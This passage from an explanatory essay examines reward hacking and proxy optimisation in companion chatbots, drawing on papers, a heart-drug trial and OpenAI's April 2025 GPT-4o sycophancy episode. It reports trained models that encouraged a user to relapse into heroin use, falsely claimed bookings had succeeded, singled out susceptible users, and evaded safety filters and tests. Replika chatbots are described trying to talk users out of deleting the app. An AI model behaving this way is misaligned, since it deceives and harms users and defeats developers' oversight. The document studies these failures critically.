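Across these replies, engagement and benefit have a correlation of about 0.76. The chatbot uses best-of-N, as Chai's did, and picks the candidate with the highest engagement score.

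| N | Hooking replies sent | Mean engagement | Mean benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.06 | 3.91 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 5.92 | 5.33 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 6.59 | 4.37 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 7.90 | 0.78 |

The chatbot sends a dull reply only if all N candidates are dull, which has a probability of 0.495^N. With four candidates, this probability is 6%, and most of the early gain comes from sending fewer dull replies. The chatbot sends a hooking reply if at least one candidate is hooking, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99^N. Once the dull replies are gone, drawing more candidates only replaces good replies with hooking ones.

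Benefit peaks at N = 5. From N = 21, users are worse off than if the chatbot had sent its first candidate every time, and from N = 79 the average reply does harm. Engagement rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only engagement would think the chatbot was steadily improving.

A higher correlation delays the harm but doesn't prevent it. If only one candidate in a thousand is hooking and the rest are split evenly between good and dull, the correlation is 0.97, but once N reaches 202, users are still worse off than they would be without selection. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example in which true quality makes up 60% of the reward. The worst of three outputs scores highest, by 0.64 to 0.62, because it does so well on the other 40%.

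### Four ways a proxy and a goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. Suppose an app introduces lonely people to each other by phone and keeps the pairs whose first call lasted longest. Some of those pairs got on well, and others had a free evening. If compatibility and luck vary equally and follow normal distributions, a pair's compatibility will on average be half as far above the norm as the length of their call suggests. Keeping the pairs with the longest calls is still the best choice available. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, describes this variant as the most benign and the hardest to avoid.

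In extremal Goodhart, the relationship between proxy and goal changes at extreme values. Friends who exchange ten messages a day are probably closer than friends who exchange one a month, but someone who sends a partner two hundred messages a day may be checking up on them. The hooking replies are an example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation pushes a language model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

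Causal Goodhart occurs when someone mistakes a correlation between a proxy and a goal for a causal effect. People with many close friends get many birthday messages, but an app that prompts every contact to send one raises the count without bringing anybody closer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a chatbot example. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

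Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone with a different goal games the proxy. If a feed ranks posts by the number of comments, people who want an audience will write posts that start arguments, even if the ranking model never changes. *CHASE* (2026) studies such a case, in which outside agents rewrite content to suit a fixed ranker and so change the whole pool of content it ranks.

Even without gaming or causal mistakes, selection can do harm if extreme errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus an error and prove that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur (the tail of the error distribution). If large errors are much rarer than large benefits, the highest-scoring replies are mostly helpful. If errors have the longer tail, the highest-scoring replies are mostly those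 with the largest errors. Further optimisation is then either useless or harmful, which they call the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law.

### Proxies that can never fail

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) shows that proxies are rarely safe to optimise without limit. Under the paper's definition, a proxy is hackable if switching from some policy to another raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

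A proxy can rank individual replies correctly and still fail when optimised. Suppose three replies earn engagement of 6, 3 and 2 and bring benefits of 6, 5 and 2, so both measures rank them in the same order. A chatbot that always sends the middle reply averages 3 for engagement and 5 for benefit. Switching to a coin toss between the best and worst replies raises average engagement to 4 but lowers average benefit to 4.

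Skalse and colleagues prove that when the system can choose any policy, including randomised ones, an unhackable proxy must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equal. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions. Restricting the choice to policies that score well on the proxy doesn't avoid this problem, but restricting it to a finite list can. For any finite list of policies that behave differently, some informative proxy is unhackable without matching the true ranking exactly. A company choosing between four finished versions of a chatbot has such a list, but minutes of conversation may not be a safe proxy.

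Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy can count as hackable because of policies that training might never reach, so a hackable proxy may still work well in practice.

### Rewards that leave something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when a reward omits something people value. In their example, the designer of a feed cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The example measures each as a number, and the total value is the sum of the four. Attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100.

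Suppose revenue and engagement quality start at 1, while diversity and community well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. A feed rewarded only for revenue and engagement quality raises those two at the expense of the others. When all four reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. The feed's reward can still increase, so optimisation continues until revenue and engagement quality are about 7.1 and the others are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that total value eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes they put in the reward.

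Their general theorem covers any fixed reward that omits at least one valued attribute. It assumes that more of each attribute is always better, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad overall. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, continued optimisation eventually brings total value below any given level. Time with a chatbot also competes with sleep and phone calls, but it can displace only as many hours as the evening has.

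Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss. The designer can stop the system from affecting the omitted attributes, or can keep revising the reward to include whatever matters most at the time. Revision works if the system changes things slowly and doesn't waste resources, and if the designer can see the current state of every attribute. The developer of a companion chatbot can't meet that last condition, because they can't see how lonely users are.

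A reward that includes the real goal may still fail if it also rewards a step towards that goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for the step can make a system stop there. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 points when a user repairs a friendship and 1 point for each evening of conversation, because it helps users by talking with them. After a repair, the user stays away for 200 evenings. Repairing friendships then gives the chatbot about half a point per evening, while prolonging the conversations gives it a whole point, so a chatbot that maximises its long-run average reward will keep the user talking.

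### Staying close to ordinary behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from the situation of the developer with a hundred reviewed replies. They assume a reference policy, such as the chatbot before it was optimised for engagement, under which the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation r. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. In the terms of the chatbot example, they prove that

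(B − B₀)/σ_B ≥ (1/r) × [(E − E₀)/σ_E − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here B and E are mean benefit and mean engagement under the new policy, B₀ and E₀ are the same means under the reference policy, and σ_B and σ_E are the standard deviations under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy. It is the ratio of each reply's new frequency to its old one, averaged over the replies the new policy sends, minus 1. This requires that the new policy never does anything the reference policy never does.

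For the three kinds of reply, the formula guarantees a mean benefit of at least 4.80 at N = 4, 4.34 at N = 16 and 0.36 at N = 64. The true values are 5.33, 4.37 and 0.78, so anyone relying on the guarantee would be right to avoid N = 64.

The formula also suggests what to optimise. Since the developer can't observe benefit directly, the system should maximise

E − λ√χ², where λ = σ_E√(1 − r²)

A weaker correlation requires a larger penalty. In the example, λ is about 1.36, and the best policy sends good replies 95% of the time, hooking ones 5% of the time and dull ones never. Its mean benefit is 5.45, slightly higher than for any N.

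Setting λ correctly requires knowing r, which is hard to estimate when harms are rare. A random sample of a hundred replies has a 37% chance of containing no hooking reply. The correlation in such a sample would be exactly 1, so the penalty would be zero and the chatbot would learn to send hooking replies every time.

Developers already use a similar penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in preference training. At N = 64, hooking replies are 47 times as common as under the reference policy. The KL penalty grows with the logarithm of that ratio (3.9), whereas the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself (47), so it does more to stop rare replies from becoming common.

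Laidlaw and colleagues also recommend penalising changes in the situations a system brings about, not just in its individual actions. In a simulation of diabetes care, the proxy put too much weight on the cost of insulin. Giving slightly less insulin each time hardly changed any single decision but eventually took glucose far outside the healthy range. The true reward was about −73,000 under the reference policy and −599,000 after training on the proxy alone. The best penalty on situations and actions together raised it to about −48,000, while penalties on actions alone brought no improvement. A companion chatbot could cause a similar drift if each reply discouraged outside contact slightly more than the reference policy would.

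Training on the proxy without a penalty made the true reward worse in all five test settings. In a traffic simulation, for example, rewarding average speed taught automated cars to block on-ramps so that highway traffic could flow freely. Penalties prevented this kind of failure, but the researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer who cannot measure the true reward cannot choose the strength this way. Penalties also limit improvement by keeping the policy close to the reference policy. In a pandemic simulation, the best penalised policy achieved only about a fifth of the gain from training on the true reward.

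### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they judge a drug by a surrogate because the outcome they care about takes years to appear. Prentice's *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989) proposed a strict criterion: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The main working condition is

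P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

where T is the true outcome, S the surrogate and Z the treatment. Once a doctor knows the surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help to predict the outcome.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), two drugs improved a proxy correlated with sudden death but more than doubled the death rate. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are at greater risk of sudden death, and the drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the extra beats. The researchers first tried the trial's drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats had been suppressed to receive a drug or a placebo. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7%) over an average of ten months, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The researchers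 stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial.

Statisticians call this a surrogate paradox. The treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values are correlated with better outcomes, but the treatment still does harm. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint* lists four working conditions for a valid surrogate, based on Prentice's criterion. The table applies them to the heart drugs and to a new version of a companion chatbot.

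| Condition | Heart drugs | New chatbot version |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment improves the surrogate | Met: extra beats fell | Often met: companies test for higher engagement |
| The treatment improves the outcome | Failed: deaths rose | Unknown unless a randomised trial measures well-being |
| The surrogate and the outcome are correlated | Met: extra beats predicted sudden death | Uncertain, even in direction |
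| The treatment has no further effect on the outcome once the surrogate is known | Failed: deaths rose although extra beats fell | Fails if what the chatbot says matters, as well as how long people talk |

A developer who wants to use engagement as a surrogate for well-being needs the two to be positively correlated, and for companion chatbots they may not be. Zhang and colleagues found that people who used Character.AI more intensively, or disclosed more to it, later had lower well-being if they kept up that use, though the associations were small and the evidence is observational.

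Even when engagement and well-being are positively correlated, raising engagement can fail to improve well-being, or can reduce it, for several reasons. A new version of a chatbot may have a separate harmful effect. For example, it might hold people's attention with interesting conversation but also flatter them, making them less likely to apologise to a friend. Engagement and well-being may also share a cause. People with more energy might both talk to the chatbot more and see their friends more, in which case making conversations longer would not help their friendships.

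The new version may also increase use among people who don't benefit from the extra time and reduce it among people who were benefiting. Suppose a tenth of users talk for an hour longer and gain nothing, while everyone else loses five minutes that were doing them good. Average use rises by a minute and a half and average well-being falls, even though more time with the chatbot harms nobody.

A proxy can meet Prentice's main condition and still cause harm when maximised. Among the three kinds of reply, any reply with an engagement score of 10 has a benefit of −5, whatever N the developer chose, so engagement meets the condition perfectly. A developer who knew the benefit at each score could stop rewarding scores of 10. Maximising average engagement does harm here because benefit falls at the top of the scale.

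Prentice's criterion is also too strict to use as a pass mark. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* describes its main requirement as probably unrealistic, and *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use. A measure can still be useful if it captures all but a small part of a treatment's effect.

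### When a proxy is good enough

Developers can't avoid proxies, and many proxies work. Although their theorem is discouraging, Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking with some care. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) tests best-of-N on some datasets where reward hacking occurs and others where it does not. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), stronger optimisation can in principle steadily improve the true reward, steadily reduce it, improve it and then reduce it, or reduce it and then improve it.

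*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves in an abstract model that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But it also proves that a proxy with very little of that information can improve on the present situation if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

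To find the right amount of optimisation, a developer has to measure benefit at the amount they intend to use. In the example with three kinds of reply, a developer who could measure each reply's benefit perfectly would need about 175 replies each at N = 4 and N = 16 to detect the fall in benefit four times out of five. If each measurement had a typical error of 10 points, they would need nearly 1,900 replies in each group.

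Removing harmful extremes allows stronger optimisation. A filter that caught nine in ten hooking replies would move the point at which users become worse off from N = 21 to about N = 200. The filter has to identify hooking replies by something other than their engagement scores, since an unusually helpful real reply might also score 10.

A proxy is safer when the system can't easily raise it without producing the outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* recommends surrogates that lie on the causal path from treatment to outcome. Handshakes suit a greeting robot for this reason, but a companion chatbot can prolong a conversation in many ways that don't reduce loneliness.

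Developers can also limit what they use a proxy to decide. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a model trained on whether users of a conversational AI return within six hours. Its predictions help developers choose which candidate versions get the limited places in live experiments, but the paper rules out using them to approve a launch or measure users' welfare. This reduces the influence of a bad prediction, but those experiments still measure engagement, over seven days. The paper also warns that the screening could reject a version that helps an underrepresented group but barely changes total engagement, and that none of the paper's reported metrics would reveal the loss.

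## When the system changes the person whose response it is rewarded for

A companion chatbot gets its reward from a person's responses, and it can change that person's mood, beliefs and wants. The heart drugs in CAST, by contrast, altered patients' heartbeats but had no effect on the machines that recorded them. Suppose the user who mocked a friend's singing rates the chatbot every evening. The chatbot can earn better ratings by helping to repair the friendship, but also by cheering the user up just before the rating screen appears, convincing them that the friend was never worth having, or gradually turning them into someone who would rather talk to a chatbot than spend time with other people.

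Most methods of training on human feedback assume that what people want is fixed before they use the system. Kirk and colleagues argue that a relationship with an AI system undermines this assumption because it can change both the user's preferences, which determine what the system should be rewarded for, and the user's perceptions, which determine the reward the user actually gives. They suspect that this influence is stronger than a feed's, because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to.

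### Social reward hacking

Kirk and colleagues define social reward hacking as an AI system's use of social and relational cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that raise a short-term reward but harm the user's long-term psychological well-being. The reward might be longer conversations, more personal disclosures or higher ratings. One of their examples is the companion app Replika, whose chatbots have tried to talk users out of deleting the app. Neither the system nor the user has to intend this. Kirk and colleagues think it may be most worrying when nobody does, because people at least know to guard against deliberate deception.

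Honest persuasion also changes what people believe and want, but it works through reasons they can check. Suppose a user has ignored a lump for weeks despite accurate advice from a chatbot, and books an appointment only when the chatbot adds that it is worried sick about them. This isn't quite honest persuasion, because the user responded to an expression of worry that the chatbot may not have felt. But it isn't social reward hacking either, because the user is better off for having gone.

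Good company is full of social cues, and people come back for it. A widower might talk to a chatbot every evening, sleep better, and after three months turn down a neighbour's weekly card game because he would rather stay in and talk. His usage log could be the same whatever led to that preference. If he never liked cards, the chatbot has been good company, but if months of conversation with something that never disagrees or gets tired have made the neighbours seem like hard work, the case is closer to social reward hacking.

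Ordinary sycophancy need not change the user. A chatbot that agrees with someone's wrong date for a battle leaves their belief as it was. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows how preference training can increase such agreement. To a first approximation, it does so when the reward model scores the original model's agreeing replies higher on average than its other replies. Bias in human raters' choices can create that gap. Kirk and colleagues regard sycophancy as one behaviour that can amount to social reward hacking. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a new poem every night and always hears that it is wonderful. One such reply is flattery, but after fifty, the praise may have changed how the user sees other people, so that they decide their writing group is jealous and stop going.

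Kirk and colleagues want tools that help users recognise patterns they would not endorse if they were aware of them. Such tools would help in many cases, but the widower might sincerely endorse his evenings with the chatbot, and by then it has had three months to influence how he judges them.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer trains a chatbot directly on its users' approval. Developers have reasons to do this, since users give feedback for free and satisfied users are good for business. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, played by a second language model that also scored the replies. The researchers then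 trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones, and repeated this with the updated model.

The conversations came from about 128,000 invented starting situations in four settings.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-talk: the user describes a temptation, such as drugs, theft or violence | Support for giving in | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
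| Booking-assistance: the user wants a booking, but the booking tool fails out of the user's sight | Hearing nothing about the failure | To claim a successful booking, carry on as if nothing had happened, or put the user off the idea |
| Action-advice: the user is unsure about a risky step, such as skipping medication | A good experience after taking the step | To leave out the risks |
| Political-questions: the user asks for an opinion and hints at their own | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

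Before this training, the model behaved well in almost every setting, apart from some poor replies in action-advice. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one therapy-talk conversation, a chef who had promised his wife to stay off heroin after an overdose asked about taking a little before a critic's visit. The trained model told him it was a great idea.

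In real conversations of this kind, many people would prefer a hard truth to encouragement they know is bad for them. Williams and colleagues therefore reran therapy-talk with a mixture of users, most of whom rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to pick out those users and behave appropriately with the rest. In one pair of conversations, a man called Mateo described shouting at his staff and his wife. When the notes on him described him as independent, the model praised him for facing the problem and offered to help look for its causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

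A hypothetical example shows why so few users are enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and the rest are resistant. Suppose also that sensible advice scores 8 with resistant users and 3 with susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement scores 1 with resistant users and 9 with susceptible ones.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 1.16 |
| Sensible advice for everyone | 7.90 |
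| Each group gets what it rewards | 8.02 |

Targeting the susceptible users raises the average by only 1.5%, but it doesn't lower the reward from anyone else, so training favors it if the system can distinguish the groups. A developer would see a slight improvement, and 98 users in 100 would notice no change.

The model had access to notes on each user's character, which made the two groups easy to tell apart. In follow-up experiments, half the users were susceptible and the clues were weaker: an arbitrary trait, a subtle difference in the opening message, or no clue until the user's second message. The model still learned similar behaviour, though in some versions it had slightly more trouble identifying the susceptible users.

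### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into every round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. But it did improve the model's scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the developer of a harmful chatbot could have become more confident in it. These tests were already poor at detecting the problem. Models trained in the four settings often scored no worse than the original model, and the one that targeted 2% of users scored about the same.

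As another safeguard, Williams and colleagues used a stronger language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried several versions, including one that judged conversations against written principles and one that rated harm on a five-point scale. Filtering often helped, but no version worked best in every case. In therapy-talk and political-questions, the filter removed much of the harmful material, but the model could still learn to give harmful replies from the borderline conversations that remained.

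In booking-assistance, filtering replaced one kind of deception with another. The model stopped claiming to have made bookings and began steering users away from wanting them. One user wanted a film festival pass but worried about the subtitles. When the booking tool failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first. The user may never discover that this advice followed a software error, whereas they would eventually discover a false booking.

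Reading the model's reasoning would also be an imperfect check. When the researchers let models write private notes before answering, some notes looked like deliberate strategy, but more often the models used them to argue for whatever training had rewarded.

### How far simulated users resemble real ones

The experiments are strong evidence that training can find and exploit feedback that rewards harmful replies. They can't show how many people would give such feedback, because the researchers instructed the simulated users to give it. Williams and colleagues accept that the simulated feedback isn't representative in every setting, but argue that it only has to be realistic for a small minority of users. They expect some real feedback like this because people enjoy hearing that they are right, rate replies before they see the consequences, and can't see everything the system does, and because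 a few may deliberately reward bad behaviour.

These reasons make booking-assistance the most believable setting, because even a sensible user can't see a failed tool call. A real user would discover the failure on arriving at the restaurant, but by then their thumbs-up might already be in the training data. Therapy-talk is less believable because it depends on users who reward encouragement to take heroin or hit someone, and on a chatbot that can recognise those users.

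The experiments also used a small, old model and short conversations of one or two exchanges. Training over up to ten steps was unstable and did not produce significantly more harm. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of their training method. They ran no tests with real users, which would have been expensive and hard to justify ethically.

Paid raters should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its response, whereas users supply their own history and then rate the response themselves. The newsletter Interconnects, commenting on a 2025 episode at OpenAI, suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the response.

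### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

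OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It said that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. It also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of the tests measured sycophancy, and a trial that measures users' approval can't detect it, because sycophantic responses win approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

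The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday, OpenAI began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early trial for volunteers, and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from earlier the same week, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with the user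 who is always told their poems are wonderful, because that user may be more satisfied after a year than after a week.

The episode shows that a leading company could add user ratings to its rewards, see good test results and release a worse model. It is weaker evidence for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, because the flattery was widespread enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. A model that flattered only 2% of its users might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

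### Approval and regret in real conversations

The best later evidence on real ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to classify conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude by whether they could lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't their own, or act in ways that don't reflect their values. They call this disempowerment "potential" because a single transcript rarely shows what happened to the person afterwards.

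Severe disempowerment potential was rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. The risk was much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where roughly 8% had moderate or severe potential. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence on the assistant, such as a user saying they couldn't get through the day without it. Disempowerment potential was more common in conversations where the user seemed more dependent.

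Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, for all three kinds. Where there were signs that harm had followed, ratings varied with the type of harm. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then regretted it at once and said things like "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs of this kind had below-average ratings. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave above-average ratings.

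Ratings therefore reflect harm that users have noticed, but miss harm that has changed what they believe. Part of the first result is almost automatic, because the signs of harm often included regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The ratings also cover whole conversations from a self-selected group of users, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. Randomised trials, such as a four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, are better at showing cause. Still, the results point in the same direction as the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, whose participants preferred the flattering replies.

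Sharma and colleagues found less worrying results with the kind of reward model that a developer would use. They generated 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering replies and applied best-of-N, with up to 32 candidates, using a model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more candidates didn't make disempowering replies much more or less common. This kind of model therefore doesn't seem to amplify the problem as raw ratings might, but it doesn't correct it either. The classifier used to judge the replies was noisy, which could hide a modest effect.

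In most of these conversations, the assistant didn't pressure users. They asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write, and Anthropic describes Claude as obliging them when it could have redirected them. Giving someone the verdict they want on a quarrel satisfies their request, and may also lead them to want verdicts more often.

### Earlier wants, later wants or neither

If a system changes what someone wants, a developer has to decide which of that person's wants should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* extends the Markov decision process to describe this problem. The person has a cognitive state θ, which covers anything that affects their judgement, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

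This invented example has a structure similar to one in the paper. A companion chatbot's user is either outgoing and wants to see friends, or settled and would rather stay in with the chatbot. Each evening, the chatbot either draws the user in, which leaves them settled the next day, or steps back, which leaves them outgoing. An outgoing user assigns a value of −4 to an evening when the chatbot draws them in and 2 to an evening when it steps back. A settled user assigns 5 and −1. The user starts out outgoing, and the interaction lasts ten evenings.

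| Whose wants count | Formula | Draw in every evening | Step back every evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's at the start | Σ R_θ₀(a_t) | −40 | 20 |
| The user's at the time | Σ R_θₜ(a_t) | 41 | 20 |
| The user's at the end | Σ R_θ_H(a_t) | 50 | 20 |

Here a_t is the chatbot's action on evening t, θ₀ is the user's starting state, θₜ is their state that evening, and θ_H is their state after the last evening.

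Judging by the earlier wants protects this user, who would be appalled by the alternative. But it would also keep a user withdrawn if they had already settled into that life. If the developer had recorded this user's wants during a withdrawn month, drawing them in would score 50, and the chatbot would pull them back whenever they began to miss their friends. Asking again later may not help, because a settled user will ask to stay that way. Serving earlier wants can also change them for the worse. The paper adapts a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition leads him into a life he comes to dislike, then keeps encouraging him to stay in it.

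Judging each evening by what the user wants at the time can reward the chatbot for changing the user, though it sounds more respectful. A feed does roughly this when it maximises engagement over many visits. In the example, the chatbot loses 4 on the first evening by drawing in a reluctant user and gains 5 every evening after that. Over two evenings, stepping back gives the higher total reward. Over three the choices tie, and from four onwards drawing the user in gives more. The paper proves a general version for changes that can't be undone: if the changed person yields a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

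People often judge better in hindsight, which is a reason to reward a system according to what the user wants later. But a system rewarded only this way can shape the person who judges it. It would draw the user in even if there were only one evening, because the settled user it creates values that evening at 5, while an outgoing user would have valued the alternative at 2. The paper compares this rule to ordinary preference training, in which people judge replies after reading them, so a reply can influence its own rating.

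Favoring the earlier wants does not always seem right. Suppose instead that the user dreads choir practice and the chatbot keeps urging them to go. At first they value an evening at choir at −4 and an evening at home at 2. Once they have settled in, they value choir at 5 and an evening at home at −1. The numbers are the same as before, but most people would now side with the later self. The mathematics can't distinguish the two cases. They differ in how the change came about and whether the new life is a good one, and people disagree about both.

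A developer could avoid choosing between the two selves by using the wants the user would have had if the system had done nothing. If stepping back counts as doing nothing, the chatbot then doesn't interfere with the outgoing user, but the reluctant singer also stays at home. And if someone would have grown bitter and isolated without the chatbot, the standard would be what that bitter, isolated person wants. The developer could instead treat one set of wants as authoritative, such as those the person would have if they made no mistakes in reasoning. Somebody then has to decide what those wants are, and serving them may still change the person, as it did Derek.

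The paper proposes accepting only policies that the person would rate at least as highly as the system's absence in every state they could reach. Among those, it would choose a policy that no other improves on for one state without being worse for another. Drawing the outgoing user in fails the test because their outgoing self objects. Arranging a video call with the user's sister every evening would pass if an outgoing user valued it at 3 and a settled one at 1, since both would prefer it to the chatbot stepping back. But with only the original two actions, the chatbot could do nothing, so it could never suggest the choir.

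All eight standards in the comparison either permit influence that people would reject or are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory of which version of a person to serve. But a friend who talks someone into joining a choir hasn't usually tried approaches on a million people and kept whatever got the warmest response, as an AI system rewarded for people's responses might.

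## What trials with people have found

Researchers have begun to test how chatbots affect people by randomly assigning participants to different chatbots, or to none, and following them for weeks. Lonely people seek out chatbots, so finding that heavy users are lonelier than light users doesn't show that chatbots made them lonely. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference between them is more likely to be the chatbot's effect.

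### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, so someone who enjoys choir practice looks forward to the next one. But a person addicted to drugs or gambling can want them more while enjoying them less. Picking up a phone for the tenth time in an evening without expecting much from it is a milder version of this.

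A reward based on ratings given straight after a conversation mostly reflects how much users liked it, while one based on return visits mostly reflects how much they want to come back. If liking and wanting diverge, a companion chatbot's ratings could fall while its retention rises, and neither trend would show whether its users were less lonely.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, looked for this separation over four weeks. They made five versions of Meta's language model Llama-3.1-70B that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The coldest version was formal and tool-like, while the warmest joked, expressed emotions, talked about experiences it claimed to have had and showed a personal interest in the user.

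To create the versions, the researchers added a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity as it processed text. They could set its strength anywhere from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged. This worked better than written instructions, which users can override with their own requests. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

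The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who matched the population by age, gender and race. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one version of the chatbot, and participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday. They also assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. They gave half of all participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. About nine in ten of those who started stayed until the end.

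This table compares people who had the two relationship-seeking versions with people who had the two relationship-avoiding ones. The first six measures run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, averaged over the month | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (could be chance) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
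| Feeling understood by and connected to the chatbot | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (could be chance) |

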